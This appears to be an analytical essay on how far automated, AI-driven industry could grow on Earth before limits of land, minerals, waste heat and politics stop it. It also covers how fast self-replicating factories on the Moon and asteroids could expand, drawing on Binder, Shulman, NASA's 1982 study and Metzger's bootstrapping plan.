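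The scarcest component is the precision reducer, a gearbox that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A basic humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for only 500,000 robots even if all of them went into humanoids. Dexterous hands would need many more reducers of other kinds. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and a surge in demand might raise output ten- to thirtyfold.

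Denain and Rivière think that by the end of 2030 the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year. They find 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

Binder cites this study to support his view. His model passes 20 million robots around the fourth year, which is roughly compatible with Epoch AI's middle range. At the lower, "clearly achievable" rate, there would probably be several times fewer robots by then, and growth might lag his model by about two doublings. The study is good evidence of a slow start, but it doesn't show that growth would stay slow, because it assumes that people run the factories and mostly leaves out robots building robots.

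Binder adds that robots would account for only 1.4% of an automated economy's output, and that many, such as self-driving excavators, wouldn't be humanoid. But he overstates his case when he claims that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. In his own tables, such a rise lengthens the doubling time on wartime hours from 11 months to 18.

A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that advanced chip production would be the main bottleneck, perhaps after the fourth doubling if not during the first, because the industry is very complex, has long lead times, and may not grow much faster with more investment. Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that it could make up for long lead times by building more capacity at once. He conceded that he hadn't investigated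 the question in detail, and that growth could slow severely if AI needs a thousand times more computing than he assumes.

His point about share doesn't settle the matter, because an industry can be small and still delay everything else. Another commenter suggested that robots could use older kinds of chips, which are much easier to make in quantity. That would help if AI became efficient enough to run on them.

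### Whether anyone would want it

Growth also requires demand for what industry produces. A sceptic in the same discussion asked, "who is buying a car every other day?" Binder estimates that giving everyone on Earth the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is enough demand for three or four doublings, far fewer than thirteen.

Other commenters answered that factories can keep building factories without consumers, as long as their owners have a reason to continue, such as an arms race or a grand ideological project. Binder also relies on competition, arguing that a country that consumed half its output would soon be much smaller than a rival that reinvested everything. So growth far beyond what consumers want is most likely if countries feel threatened by one another, or if somebody has a use for enormous quantities of machinery,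 such as building in space.

Governments might also block this growth. Binder expects regulation to slow automated industry but thinks competition would make stopping it very hard. Even if the United States and China both abstained, they would have to keep every other country from starting. He may underestimate how much a slow start helps opponents. For the first few years, an automated economy would bring rising prices and construction sites rather than abundance, and voters could object well before the benefits were obvious.

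Vasco Grilo, who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2026, thought the analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but revealed very little about how likely it was. That criticism is fair, because Binder calculates what would follow if machines could do every job, owners reinvested most of the output and governments allowed it, and input-output tables don't show whether those conditions will hold. His argument that they will hold is based on AI's recent progress and on the profits and power available to whoever goes first.

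Binder also argues that slow adoption would only postpone the explosion. He considers a delay of a few years negligible because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether the explosion will ever happen, but a few years could decide a race between industry on Earth and industry in space.

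## Where growth on Earth would stop

As industry on Earth grows, it will eventually run out of land, materials, ways to shed heat or public permission. After that, it can expand only in space. The sunlight reaching Earth allows at most thirteen doublings of the 19 TW the world uses now, but the practical limits all come sooner.

### Land

If Binder's solar film covered all 149 million square kilometres of Earth's land and generated 40 watts per square metre, it would produce roughly 6,000 TW. That is a little over 300 times present energy use, or 8.3 doublings.

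This figure is generous. It assumes that panels cover Antarctica, the Amazon and central London, and that Finland is as sunny as Arizona. It also doesn't account for losses from storage and transmission. On Binder's figures, storing power overnight and sending it 1,000 kilometres would require 50% more panels per watt delivered, which would reduce the total to about 4,000 TW. Better cells would raise the total, since the theoretical efficiency limit for a cell with two absorbing layers is about 46%, nearly twice the film's efficiency.

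Covering the oceans as well would bring the total to about 20,000 TW. That adds less than two doublings, and a film that machines staple to the ground would need a very different design to survive at sea. A tenth of the land, about as much as the world now uses to grow crops, would supply 600 TW, enough for five doublings. If industry doubled every year, sparing the other nine-tenths would end growth only a little over three years earlier.

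Carl Shulman, a researcher who has influenced how AI leaders picture the world after AGI, imagines a higher figure. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he describes industry harvesting 5% or 10% of the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere, enough for a million watts per person. Producing that much power, 9,000 to 17,000 TW, would take panels over much of the ocean or far better panels over most of the land.

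A shortage of land might not stop growth on Earth, because nuclear power needs much less land than solar power. Nuclear plants are slow to build, but that would matter less once land was running out.

### Minerals

Binder also calculated how much of each element his solar power system would need at different sizes. The table gives some of his results in millions of tonnes. Reserves are deposits that companies could mine profitably today, and resources also include other known or likely deposits that they might mine one day.

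| | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 at most | no figure |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | over 90,000 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6 | no figure |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | over 350 |
| Lead | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | over 2,000 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | over 260,000 |

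Caesium and iodine run short first, before 100 TW. Seawater could supply plenty of iodine at a higher price, and Binder thinks engineers could design the light-absorbing layers without caesium. By 1,000 TW the system would also need more tin and nickel than present reserves hold. Nearly all the nickel goes into batteries, so using other kinds of battery or running factories only by day would avoid that shortage. Tin may be harder to replace because the lower absorbing layer normally contains it.

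By Binder's own numbers, the system would use up all known copper resources at about 1,700 TW, with panels covering less than a third of the land. He expects copper to run short later, only once panels cover most of the land. Aluminium could replace much of the copper, as it already has in long-distance power lines.

These quantities cover only the power supply, and the machines that use the power would need metal too. The panels also last just one year, so maintaining the supply depends on recycling them. At 6,000 TW, replacing a 5% annual loss of tin would take more than half of today's reserves every year.

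Mineral reserves tend to grow when prices rise. Shulman points out that mining companies have so far avoided running out of minerals by moving to poorer ores, and according to Forethought's outline of its interview with Binder, scarcity of raw materials is not a hard barrier. Poorer ores take more energy to process, though, and copper mines already process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. Shortages would probably force several redesigns and slow growth, but heat seems more likely to stop it.

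### Heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Fission, fusion and fossil fuels release energy that would have stayed in atoms or chemical bonds, and power beamed down from orbit brings in sunlight that would have missed the planet. In each case, Earth must get warmer to radiate the extra heat into space. Solar panels on the ground add less heat because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, so the electricity mostly moves heat from where the panels are to where the power is used.

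Earth's surface measures 510 million square kilometres, so 510 TW of added heat spread evenly over it comes to 1 watt per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.7 watts per square metre, equivalent to about 1,900 TW of added heat. Most climate scientists expect that much extra heat to warm the planet by around 3°C in the long run.

Waste heat contributes little to global warming today. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts it at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added. But if waste heat doubled about six times, it would warm the Earth as much as those gases do now.

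Their model balances the heat a planet receives against the heat it radiates. For Earth, it gives

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^¼ − 1]

Here ΔT is the warming in degrees, 288 is Earth's average temperature in kelvin, Q is the added heat in watts per square metre, and 238 is the sunlight Earth absorbs, in the same units. Balbi and Lingam pick out several dangerous levels of warming, and the equation gives the added heat that would cause each.

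| Warming | Likely consequence | Added heat |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Global collapse of biodiversity | 10,000 TW |
| 12°C | Large regions too hot for people and most other mammals | 22,000 TW |
| 42°C | The planet starts losing its water to space | 88,000 TW |

The real limits are probably much lower. The equation leaves out changes such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which traps more heat. For 1,900 TW it gives only 1.1°C of warming, a little over a third of the usual estimate for the same extra heat. If that ratio held, about 4,000 TW would be enough to cause 6°C of warming. Balbi and Lingam expect their model to understate the warming.

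Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, consider a more extreme limit, the point at which added heat brings Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. If energy demand grew by 15% a year, as AI's electricity use recently has, Earth would reach that point in 67 years, according to *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their work. Annual doubling would cut this to about fourteen years. Fast growth leaves little time even before this limit, but boiling is a poor ceiling because the heat would kill everyone first.

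### How much solar power would help

Balbi and Lingam calculate that solar panels that reflected nothing and turned all the light into electricity would add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they supplied, because Earth already absorbs 70% of its sunlight and reflects the rest. At that rate, solar output could reach 6,300 TW before it warmed the planet as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide. That is slightly more than Binder's panels could generate if they covered all the land.

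Real panels add more heat because they darken more ground for each watt of electricity. If the ground reflects a quarter of the light and a panel reflects a twentieth, a panel receiving 200 watts per square metre absorbs 40 watts more than the bare ground did, which is as much as Binder's film generates. Each watt of electricity would then add about a watt of heat, and the solar ceiling would fall to around 1,900 TW. Panels over pale desert sand would add more heat, while panels over forest or sea would add very little. A fusion plant with steam turbines would add two or three watts of heat for each watt of electricity.

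Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar power for computing "thermodynamically safe" because it only redirects heat already arriving. This is roughly true for panels on dark ground, but false for a desert covered in ordinary panels.

Engineers could raise this limit by building solar panels that reflect the infrared light they can't use, or by whitening other land to compensate. Balbi and Lingam also mention reflective particles in the atmosphere and sunshades in space, though both would dim the light that the panels need. An economy using dozens of times as much power as today's might also remove the carbon dioxide that people have added to the atmosphere. Cancelling the whole 2.7 watts per square metre of heating due to greenhouse gases would allow about 1,400 TW of waste heat with no more warming than those gases cause now.

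### Why heat might push industry into space

Shulman argues that once machines can do all the work, industry keeps expanding until it meets a physical limit, such as too little space for solar panels or too much heat. The rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as Earth does. Summarizing his argument, 80,000 Hours calls waste heat the hardest of these limits to engineer around and expects it to create pressure to move economic activity off the planet. Computing could move first, because if chips in orbit were used to design a drug, only the design would have to be sent back to Earth.

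Earth's heat limit is a good reason to move computers to space, but a weaker reason to move things people want to use on Earth, such as houses, trains and air conditioning. It also restricts how much power a Dyson swarm could usefully send to Earth. Beyond about 1,900 TW, power beamed to the ground would warm the planet as much as the same power from fusion reactors, so the swarm's owner would have to use nearly all of the swarm's power in space.

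Zhu and Zhu also favour moving computing off Earth, but warn that rockets release heat too. A data centre in orbit has to run long enough to spare Earth more heat than its launch produced. SpaceX's planned AI satellite would offset the heat from burning its launch fuel in about eight weeks, so this is a small obstacle.

However, the pressure from heat might come too late. Oceans take decades to warm fully, while an industry that doubled every year would go from 510 TW to 1,900 TW in less than two years. A country would also get all the benefit of its own power stations but suffer only part of the warming, so in a race with a rival it might well keep building. Shulman suggests that governments could treat heat like carbon emissions and share out quotas, perhaps by population or past economic output. Quotas would set a firm limit on a problem that otherwise grows gradually, and the countries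 that reached theirs first would have the strongest reason to build in space.

### What people will allow

Public opposition may stop growth long before heat does. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and all but one went against the industry (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Four towns in Ohio banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centres. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new ones. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over electricity bills and pollution.

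State governments are also moving to restrict data centres. In July, New York became the first state to halt new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts, and fourteen state legislatures have introduced restrictions, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Texas has just elected a governor who called for a moratorium during the campaign (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

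The votes probably overstate national opposition, because such measures reach the ballot where people are already angry. New York's halt lasts a year at most, and a company that one town turns away can try the next. But opposition has come very early. AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to a figure from Nachtrieb and Smith quoted in *The Kelvin Limit*. Five doublings of world energy use would require solar panels over an area as large as all the world's cropland.

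Shulman replies that local bans would fail because some government would always welcome the industry. The United Arab Emirates, for example, might multiply its income a hundredfold by permitting what the United States forbade. Other governments would then see how much income they were giving up, and would fear falling behind militarily. He contrasts this with nuclear power, which many countries restricted without becoming much poorer or weaker. In his view, only an agreement among the great powers could hold back an automated economy. He thinks they are more likely to slow its growth, perhaps from doubling every month to doubling every year, than to restrict it severely.

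He is right that Ohio's voters were offered some tax revenue and the prospect of higher bills, not a hundredfold rise in income. But a haven also needs room. Binder's panels would generate only about 3 TW if they covered the whole of the Emirates, a sixth of what the world uses now. Saudi Arabia could supply 86 TW and Australia about 310. A small haven would have to rely on nuclear power, build at sea or persuade larger countries to join it. Shulman expects the industry to spread to trading partners and the oceans, but each step would give opponents another chance to stop it.

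### Whether a ban would reach space

How a ban on Earth would affect industry in space depends on what the ban covers. New York's order applies to large data centres, so it wouldn't stop a company from building or launching satellites. Rules like this favour computing in orbit, because they make data centres harder to build on the ground without restricting rockets. A general cap on energy or heat, however, would also restrict the factories that make chips, rockets and solar panels.

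Whether a ban covered space would also depend on the reason for it. Voters who objected to noise and high bills might welcome industry moving to space, although people living near launch sites would have their own complaints. Governments that wanted to stop one country from outgrowing the others would have to include space in their agreement, or countries would compete to grow there instead.

A ban would be much easier to enforce against satellites made on Earth than against industry that could copy itself. Closing a few launch sites would stop a fleet of orbiting data centres from growing. A 1,000-tonne seed for self-copying industry would need only seven Starship flights to reach low orbit, plus more to carry fuel for the rest of the journey. If it could then make nearly all its own parts, a ban that came into force a month after the last flight would hardly affect it.

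### The ceilings compared

The table shows the number of doublings from the present power use of 19 TW. The second row assumes that power use would rise in proportion to the tenfold or greater increase in output that Binder thinks would make everyone rich.

| Limit | Kind | Power, TW | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition stops growth now | Political | 19 | 0 |
| Growth stops once everyone is rich | Political | 190 | 3.3 |
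| Only a country the size of Australia allows it, using solar | Political | 310 | 4.0 |
| Added heat of 1 watt per square metre | Climatic | 510 | 4.7 |
| Solar on a tenth of the land | Physical and political | 600 | 5.0 |
| Known copper resources, with Binder's design | Physical | 1,700 | 6.5 |
| Added heat equal to a doubling of carbon dioxide | Climatic | 1,900 | 6.6 |
| Solar on all land | Physical | 6,000 | 8.3 |
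| The same warming, from perfect solar panels | Climatic | 6,300 | 8.4 |
| 6°C of warming in Balbi and Lingam's model | Climatic | 10,000 | 9.1 |
| Solar on all land and sea | Physical | 20,000 | 10.1 |
| All sunlight striking Earth | Physical | 174,000 | 13.2 |

If politics allows, power use seems most likely to grow until it reaches between 500 and 6,000 TW, after roughly five to eight doublings. The solar rows would have a little over one more doubling if we counted only the about 8 TW of useful power the world gets today.

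The point at which growth stops also affects how far ahead the leading bloc is. By Davidson's equation, if output rises in proportion to power, a bloc that starts with 51% of the world economy would have 52% if growth stopped after one doubling, 72% at 510 TW and 89% at 1,900 TW. A bloc that starts with 60% would have 68%, 96% and 99%. An early political halt would therefore leave rivals with close to their starting shares, and space would still be open to both.

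## How fast industry could grow off Earth

Space would still have room for industry after Earth had run out, but how much that matters depends on how quickly industry could expand there. Companies can build equipment on Earth and launch it, but then capacity in space grows only as fast as factories and rockets on the ground allow. Alternatively, machines in space can build more machines from local rock and sunlight, which can then build others, so growth compounds. Estimates of growth through launches are fairly reliable because rockets already exist. Estimates of growth through self-replicating machines come from a few theoretical studies, which largely assume their growth rates.

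### What a launch costs in energy

In Forethought's slow scenario for orbital data centres, 1,095 Starship launches put about 4 gigawatts in orbit, or 3.7 megawatts each. About 1,000 tonnes of each rocket's propellant is methane, which releases 50 megajoules per kilogram when it burns, so

1,000,000 kg × 50 MJ/kg = 50 terajoules

50 terajoules / 3.7 megawatts ≈ 13.5 million seconds

The satellites on one rocket would therefore take about five months to generate as much energy as the launch fuel contained.

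The five-month payback time depends on several assumptions. Making the liquid oxygen takes electricity, which would add roughly a tenth. If Starship eventually carries 200 tonnes, as SpaceX expects, the payback time falls to just under four months. It is also shorter if the methane is counted as the electricity it could have generated. A good gas-fired power station turns a little over half of the fuel's heat into electricity, so the methane burned in the rocket could have produced about 27 terajoules, which the satellites would repay in under three months. But an economy without cheap gas would have to make its methane from water, carbon dioxide and electricity. That takes about twice the energy the fuel contains, so the payback time would be closer to ten months.

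Computers, radiators and structure make up more than half the weight of those satellites. A rocket that carried only solar panels would do much better.

| What the rocket carries | Average power per launch, MW | Days to repay the launch fuel | Launches for 19 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre satellites, slow scenario | 3.7 | 158 | 5.2 million |
| SpaceX's planned AI satellites | 10.5 | 55 | 1.8 million |
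| Solar panels like Starlink's | 13 | 45 | 1.5 million |
| Stripped-down solar panels | 27 | 21 | 0.7 million |

The two rows for panels are based on the output of new panels. Cheap silicon cells would lose about a third of that output over five years in orbit.

With today's panels, orbit compares well with the ground. A panel on the ground takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it. In orbit it would collect roughly four times as much sunlight, so it would repay that energy in three months, and the launch fuel would add another month and a half. (This assumes that a light panel takes as much energy to make as a heavy one of the same area, which is probably too pessimistic.)

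Better panels would remove this advantage. On the ground, Binder's solar film, at 100 grams per square metre, would take 28 hours to generate the energy used to make it. In orbit it would produce about eight times as much power, so this would take three and a half hours. But launching a square metre would take about 33 megajoules of fuel, eight times the energy needed to make the film, and generating that much would take another 29 hours. The film would therefore take about as long to recover the energy invested in it in orbit as on the ground, not counting a frame to hold it in orbit or wiring on the ground.

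Energy, then, wouldn't prevent a large expansion into orbit. But a short energy payback time doesn't mean an orbiting fleet could power its own growth, because its electricity can't run the factories in Texas that build the next satellites unless somebody beams it down. The number of launches is a much tighter limit. At 10,000 launches a year, the rate Musk wants by 2030, putting up 19 TW of even the lightest panels in the table would take 70 years, and the early panels would wear out long before then.

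### A factory that builds factories

The best-known plan for local manufacturing is a lunar factory that a NASA team designed in the summer of 1980. *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) describes a 100-tonne seed that lands on the Moon and grows into the factory. Robots first put up a small solar array for temporary power, and five paving robots lay a platform. Other robots mine the soil around its edge. A chemical plant separates the soil into useful elements, a fabrication section turns them into parts, and robots assemble the parts into more machines under a roof of solar cells. The finished factory is 120 metres across and uses 1.7 megawatts. It takes a year of working time to set up, and then makes 100 tonnes a year of the kinds of machinery it contains.

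A working year in this plan lasts two calendar years, presumably because the factory runs on sunlight and the Moon is dark half the time. If every factory builds its own copy, the total doubles every two calendar years. The team also considered a faster method, in which all the factories work together on one copy at a time, so that each new one starts contributing sooner. The time to reach N factories, in working years, is then

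T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

For large N, this means the number of factories grows by a factor of about 2.72 each working year, so it doubles every 17 calendar months. At that rate, one seed would grow to match the world's 19 TW in about 34 calendar years. If each factory instead copied itself, this would take about 49 years. The team's more dramatic claims, such as an output of about four billion tonnes a year after 18 years, are in working years, so those 18 years would be 36 calendar years.

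These growth rates are less informative than they look because the team started by assuming that a 100-tonne factory could make 100 tonnes a year, then estimated the machinery and power this would take. Its power estimates for the factory's parts add up to between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts. At the high end, making 100 tonnes a year would take nearly seven times the planned power.

### Starting with cruder machines

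Landing a complete factory and getting it all to work at once would be difficult. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013) proposed starting with a smaller set of machines that couldn't copy itself. The set would weigh 7.7 tonnes and include five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. People on Earth would operate the robots at first, despite a signal delay of about two and a half seconds.

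The first set of machines would build a second out of poor lunar alloys, which would make the new machines two and a half times as heavy. Later generations would improve by repeating Earth's industrial development with knowledge that already exists. The third would make 90% of its own electronics, the fifth 99%, and the sixth everything.

Metzger and colleagues modelled the growth of lunar industry in a spreadsheet, with two years between generations of machines. If the machines work at full speed, a total of 41 tonnes landed from Earth leads to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots on the Moon. At half speed, the process requires only 12 tonnes from Earth, but the result is 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. Halving the production rate results in about 250 times less equipment because the difference compounds with every generation.

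At full speed, equipment doubles about once a year during the first six generations. Metzger and colleagues then assume that energy use triples every year, or doubles every seven to eight months. They don't derive this rate from the machines in their model. At that rate, starting from the fifth generation's 32 megawatts, lunar industry would pass American energy use within 11 years and the world's in about 12.

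The early growth depends heavily on how fast the printers work. The model assumes they print 0.5 kilograms an hour, but commercial machines at the time printed 0.10 to 0.15. At that slower speed, each generation could take up to ten years. Metzger and colleagues expected casting to help, since printers could make moulds and robots could finish the castings.

Shaping metal shouldn't prevent a lunar industry from doubling in well under a year. In *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, Shubov (2021) measures how long industrial machines take to produce their own mass. A plate-rolling machine takes two days, and a machine for making nuts takes 10 to 26. Shubov estimates 12 to 20 days for the whole sequence of about five machines and assembly robots that turns raw metal into a finished product. A 97-kilogram metal printer would take about a month to print its own mass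 in steel. The refineries and chemical plants that supply the metal may be slower.

Shubov's plan is less ambitious than NASA's. His factory would make simple parts locally and import complicated ones until it had grown enough to make almost everything itself. People would guide it from Earth if it was on the Moon, and in person if it was on Mercury, Mars or an asteroid. He allows about ten years for setup, then expects 10 to 12 doublings to bring a colony to between 20 and 50 gigawatts, which implies a starting power of 10 to 20 megawatts. He doesn't specify the doubling time, but says that if it were under a year, the factory could become a large colony within two decades.

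| | Doubling time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, each factory copies itself | 2 years | A factory makes its own mass in a working year |
| NASA, factories cooperate | 17 months | The same |
| Metzger and colleagues, first six generations | About 1 year | Printers work at full speed, with sunlight 70% of the time |
| Metzger and colleagues, later growth | 7 to 8 months | Energy use triples every year |
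| Armstrong and Sandberg, Mercury | 7 to 8 months | Mines and factories cost nothing |

The agreement on roughly a year is weak evidence because several of these rates are starting assumptions. The rates are also close to Binder's estimates for automated industry on Earth, which are 9 to 14 months with today's technology and 4 to 8 months with leaner factories. They therefore give no reason to expect the same machines to copy themselves faster on the Moon.

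Transformative AI would fill one of the largest gaps in these plans. In *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, Metzger (2016) identifies greater robot autonomy as the main missing technology, since an industry that needs a human operator for every machine can't grow much. But he warns that without people nearby to repair broken hardware, his earlier model "may prove far too simplistic". An AI that could design a repair would still need working hands, tools and spare parts on the Moon to carry it out.

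Getting the seed to the Moon looks manageable. Each kilogram landed near the lunar poles requires about four in low Earth orbit, so the 41 tonnes in the larger version of Metzger's plan would need little more than one Starship load. The hardware would cost far more than the transport. Metzger puts the two versions of the plan at $17 billion and $60 billion using the International Space Station's cost per tonne, though he expects factory equipment to be much cheaper than equipment that has to keep astronauts alive.

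### What the last few per cent would cost

At 95% closure, every 100 tonnes of new machinery needs 5 tonnes from Earth. A small industry would be nearly independent at that level, but one the size of the present world economy would have an enormous shipping bill.

NASA's factory uses 17 watts per kilogram of its mass, so 19 TW of lunar industry built to that design would weigh about 1.1 billion tonnes. Of a 150-tonne Starship load in low orbit, about 37.5 tonnes would reach the Moon's surface.

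| Closure | Tonnes from Earth per 100 built | Total landed for 19 TW, million tonnes | Starship loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 224 | 6 million |
| 90% | 10 | 112 | 3 million |
| 95% | 5 | 56 | 1.5 million |
| 99% | 1 | 11 | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 30,000 |

At 95% closure, the lunar industry would need as many rocket loads as it would take to put 19 TW of Starlink-type panels directly into orbit. Building the lunar industry would be a better use of the rockets, because it would produce a billion tonnes of mines and factories as well as the power, but it would rely on Earth just as heavily.

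The shortage would arrive suddenly. Suppose this industry starts at 100 tonnes, doubles every year and receives 10,000 Starship loads annually. Those loads would deliver 375,000 tonnes a year, enough for 7.5 million tonnes of new machinery. For about 16 years, that would be more than the industry could use. By then it would have around 130 gigawatts and could add only another 130 gigawatts a year, so it would need about a century and a half to reach 19 TW. At 99% closure, the same deliveries would support five times as much growth, and reaching 19 TW would take about 30 years from the point when deliveries became the limit. A growing economy on Earth could build more rockets, but industry in space would then be growing at Earth's pace again.

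The NASA team cited preliminary studies that put achievable closure at 90% to 96%, but those studies covered factories making particular products, not copies of themselves. Metzger later described the 100-tonne lunar factory as only 80% closed, and argued that a fully closed one would have to be heavier. The parts a factory could not make for itself, which the NASA team called "vitamin parts", would include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

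In Metzger and colleagues' model, electronics make up 390 kilograms of the first 7.7-tonne shipment, or about 5%. An industry that made everything else would therefore have 95% closure. If it also made nine-tenths of its electronics by mass, as their third generation does, closure would rise to 99.5%. Chips are light but very hard to make, so a settlement could reach high closure by making circuit boards, motors and housings and importing only the chips. But Metzger and colleagues think that within a few decades even the chips alone would become too expensive to launch.

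Filling each remaining gap takes more machines, whose own parts may create new gaps. *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* gives a test of whether this process ends. The list of parts the factory must make grows forever if each part requires, on average, one or more new kinds of part, but has a limit if the average is below one. A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part would end up with 2,000 if each needed an average of 0.5 new kinds, or 20,000 if each needed 0.95. The process must end at some point, because the world economy makes all its own machines, but the NASA team concluded that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient economy could be.

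A self-sufficient factory also has to obtain every element it uses locally. The NASA team estimated that a factory built from 18 elements would need to process about 45 tonnes of lunar soil for each tonne of machinery, while one that used the 84 elements found in American industry would need to process almost 3,000. Engineers would therefore do better to design lunar machines around elements that are common in the soil than to copy machines from Earth.

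Counting only finished machines also makes closure look better than it is. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) warns against leaving out the pure chemicals, electrodes and process gases that a plant uses up. A refinery that makes all its own beams but loses a little imported acid with every batch will stop when the acid runs out, and a larger refinery will lose more acid.

### Night, distance and missing elements

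At most places on the Moon, night lasts two weeks, so a solar-powered factory must shut down, store enough energy to last until morning or accept a much smaller output. Metzger and colleagues assume a site near the poles, where panels that follow the Sun might power the factory 70% of the time, compared with 40% closer to the equator. If the factory runs only 40% of the time, the final industry is less than a tenth as large.

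Nuclear power would avoid the problem. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, favours fission reactors fuelled from lunar material, but reactors and fuel processing would add many more parts to the list. Shubov thinks even solar cells might be too difficult for a lunar base to make, because they contain semiconductor layers less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. In Metzger and colleagues' plan, the first generation would already make them. If Shubov is right, the base could import bare cells, which already produced 1,700 watts per kilogram in 1989, and make the glass and frames from lunar material. For a factory like NASA's, importing all the cells would limit closure to 99%.

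Lunar soil contains only about 100 grams of carbon per tonne and even less nitrogen, and industry needs both for plastics, rubber and many chemicals. The ice in craters near the poles contains more of both. Its discovery answers an older objection that the Moon lacked essential elements. But Shubov cites estimates of only 430 to 660 million tonnes of ice, less than the weight of the 19 TW industry in the closure example, and rocket operators would also want the ice for propellant. For this reason, Metzger and colleagues recommend moving to the asteroid belt as soon as possible. Ellery argues that adding material from asteroids would allow full closure on the Moon.

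Asteroids have plenty of carbon, water and metal, but they are far away. NASA's OSIRIS-REx took more than two years to reach Bennu, an asteroid that comes relatively close to Earth. During a two-year flight, industry on Earth would double twice if it doubled every year, and 24 times if it doubled every month. At the monthly rate, a replacement part that arrived two years late would be practically useless.

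In Metzger and colleagues' plan for reaching the dwarf planet Ceres, in the main asteroid belt, six ships carry 72 tonnes of equipment and burn about 1,400 tonnes of hydrogen and oxygen from the Moon, nearly 20 tonnes for each tonne delivered. Electric engines need much less propellant, but they push gently, so the journey would still be slow.

The machines are mostly unproven. When Metzger and colleagues wrote, NASA had field-tested basic oxygen plants on a volcano in Hawaii, but not the more complicated chemical processes that a factory would need. Poor ore, rejected batches and slow recovery from faults could limit output before a shortage of power does. According to *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, making lunar oxygen takes 24.3 kilowatt-hours per kilogram from soil containing 10% ilmenite, an iron and titanium ore. At that rate, a plant making 100 tonnes a year would need only 0.28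 megawatts.

### What space offers in return

Away from the Moon's surface, sunlight can be nearly constant. Panels in orbit don't need glass to survive hail or frames to survive wind. Even in the main asteroid belt, where sunlight is seven to eight times weaker than near Earth, a panel that always faces the Sun receives about 180 watts per square metre, close to the 200 that a sunny site on Earth averages over day and night.

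The Moon's low gravity would matter most to an industry that had already begun making heavy goods there. Throwing a kilogram off the Moon takes at least 2.8 megajoules. An electromagnetic launcher that wasted half its energy would use about 6 megajoules, compared with the 330 megajoules of fuel that Starship burns to put a kilogram into low Earth orbit. A Starlink-type solar panel launched this way would take less than a day to generate the energy used to launch it. The Moon also has no air to slow the cargo, so the launcher can sit on the ground.

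This makes the Moon a plausible source of panels and structures for orbit, even if it never makes chips, and would also help an industry outgrow the Moon's limited surface. About three billion of NASA's factories would cover that surface completely. At 1.7 megawatts each, they would use 5,100 TW, a little less than Binder's film could supply if it covered all the land on Earth.

Beyond the Moon, industrial growth would not be limited by land or by the total waste heat that would threaten Earth after five or six doublings. Individual machines would still need radiators, but their combined heat wouldn't damage a climate. There would also be no local residents to vote against new industry.

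Most of these advantages let growth continue for longer or make a large industry cheaper to run. The obstacles come mainly at the start, when a small industry has few machines, no spare parts and a supplier at least several days away. Industry in space might therefore grow more slowly than industry on Earth for its first ten or fifteen doublings, even if it later had much more room to grow.

### How likely anyone thinks it is

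In a July 2026 Epoch AI essay, JS Denain and Anson Ho complained that few people have worked out how hard futuristic technologies would be to build. They were giving their own view rather than the organisation's. They quote the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects AI to develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AI agents starts inventing. Denain and Ho find it plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it automated AI research, but they are less sure that a lack of brilliant workers is the only obstacle to a Dyson swarm.

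An Epoch AI essay proposes defining one technology precisely, stating what AI is available, and then estimating the time or resources needed to build it. The AI might, for example, be able to do any remote worker's job on a single Nvidia H100 chip. One objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would invent. The essay replies that researchers can start with a weaker case. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build the technology in a few years, much smarter ones surely could too. If they couldn't, the calculation would at least identify what smarter AIs would have to do better.

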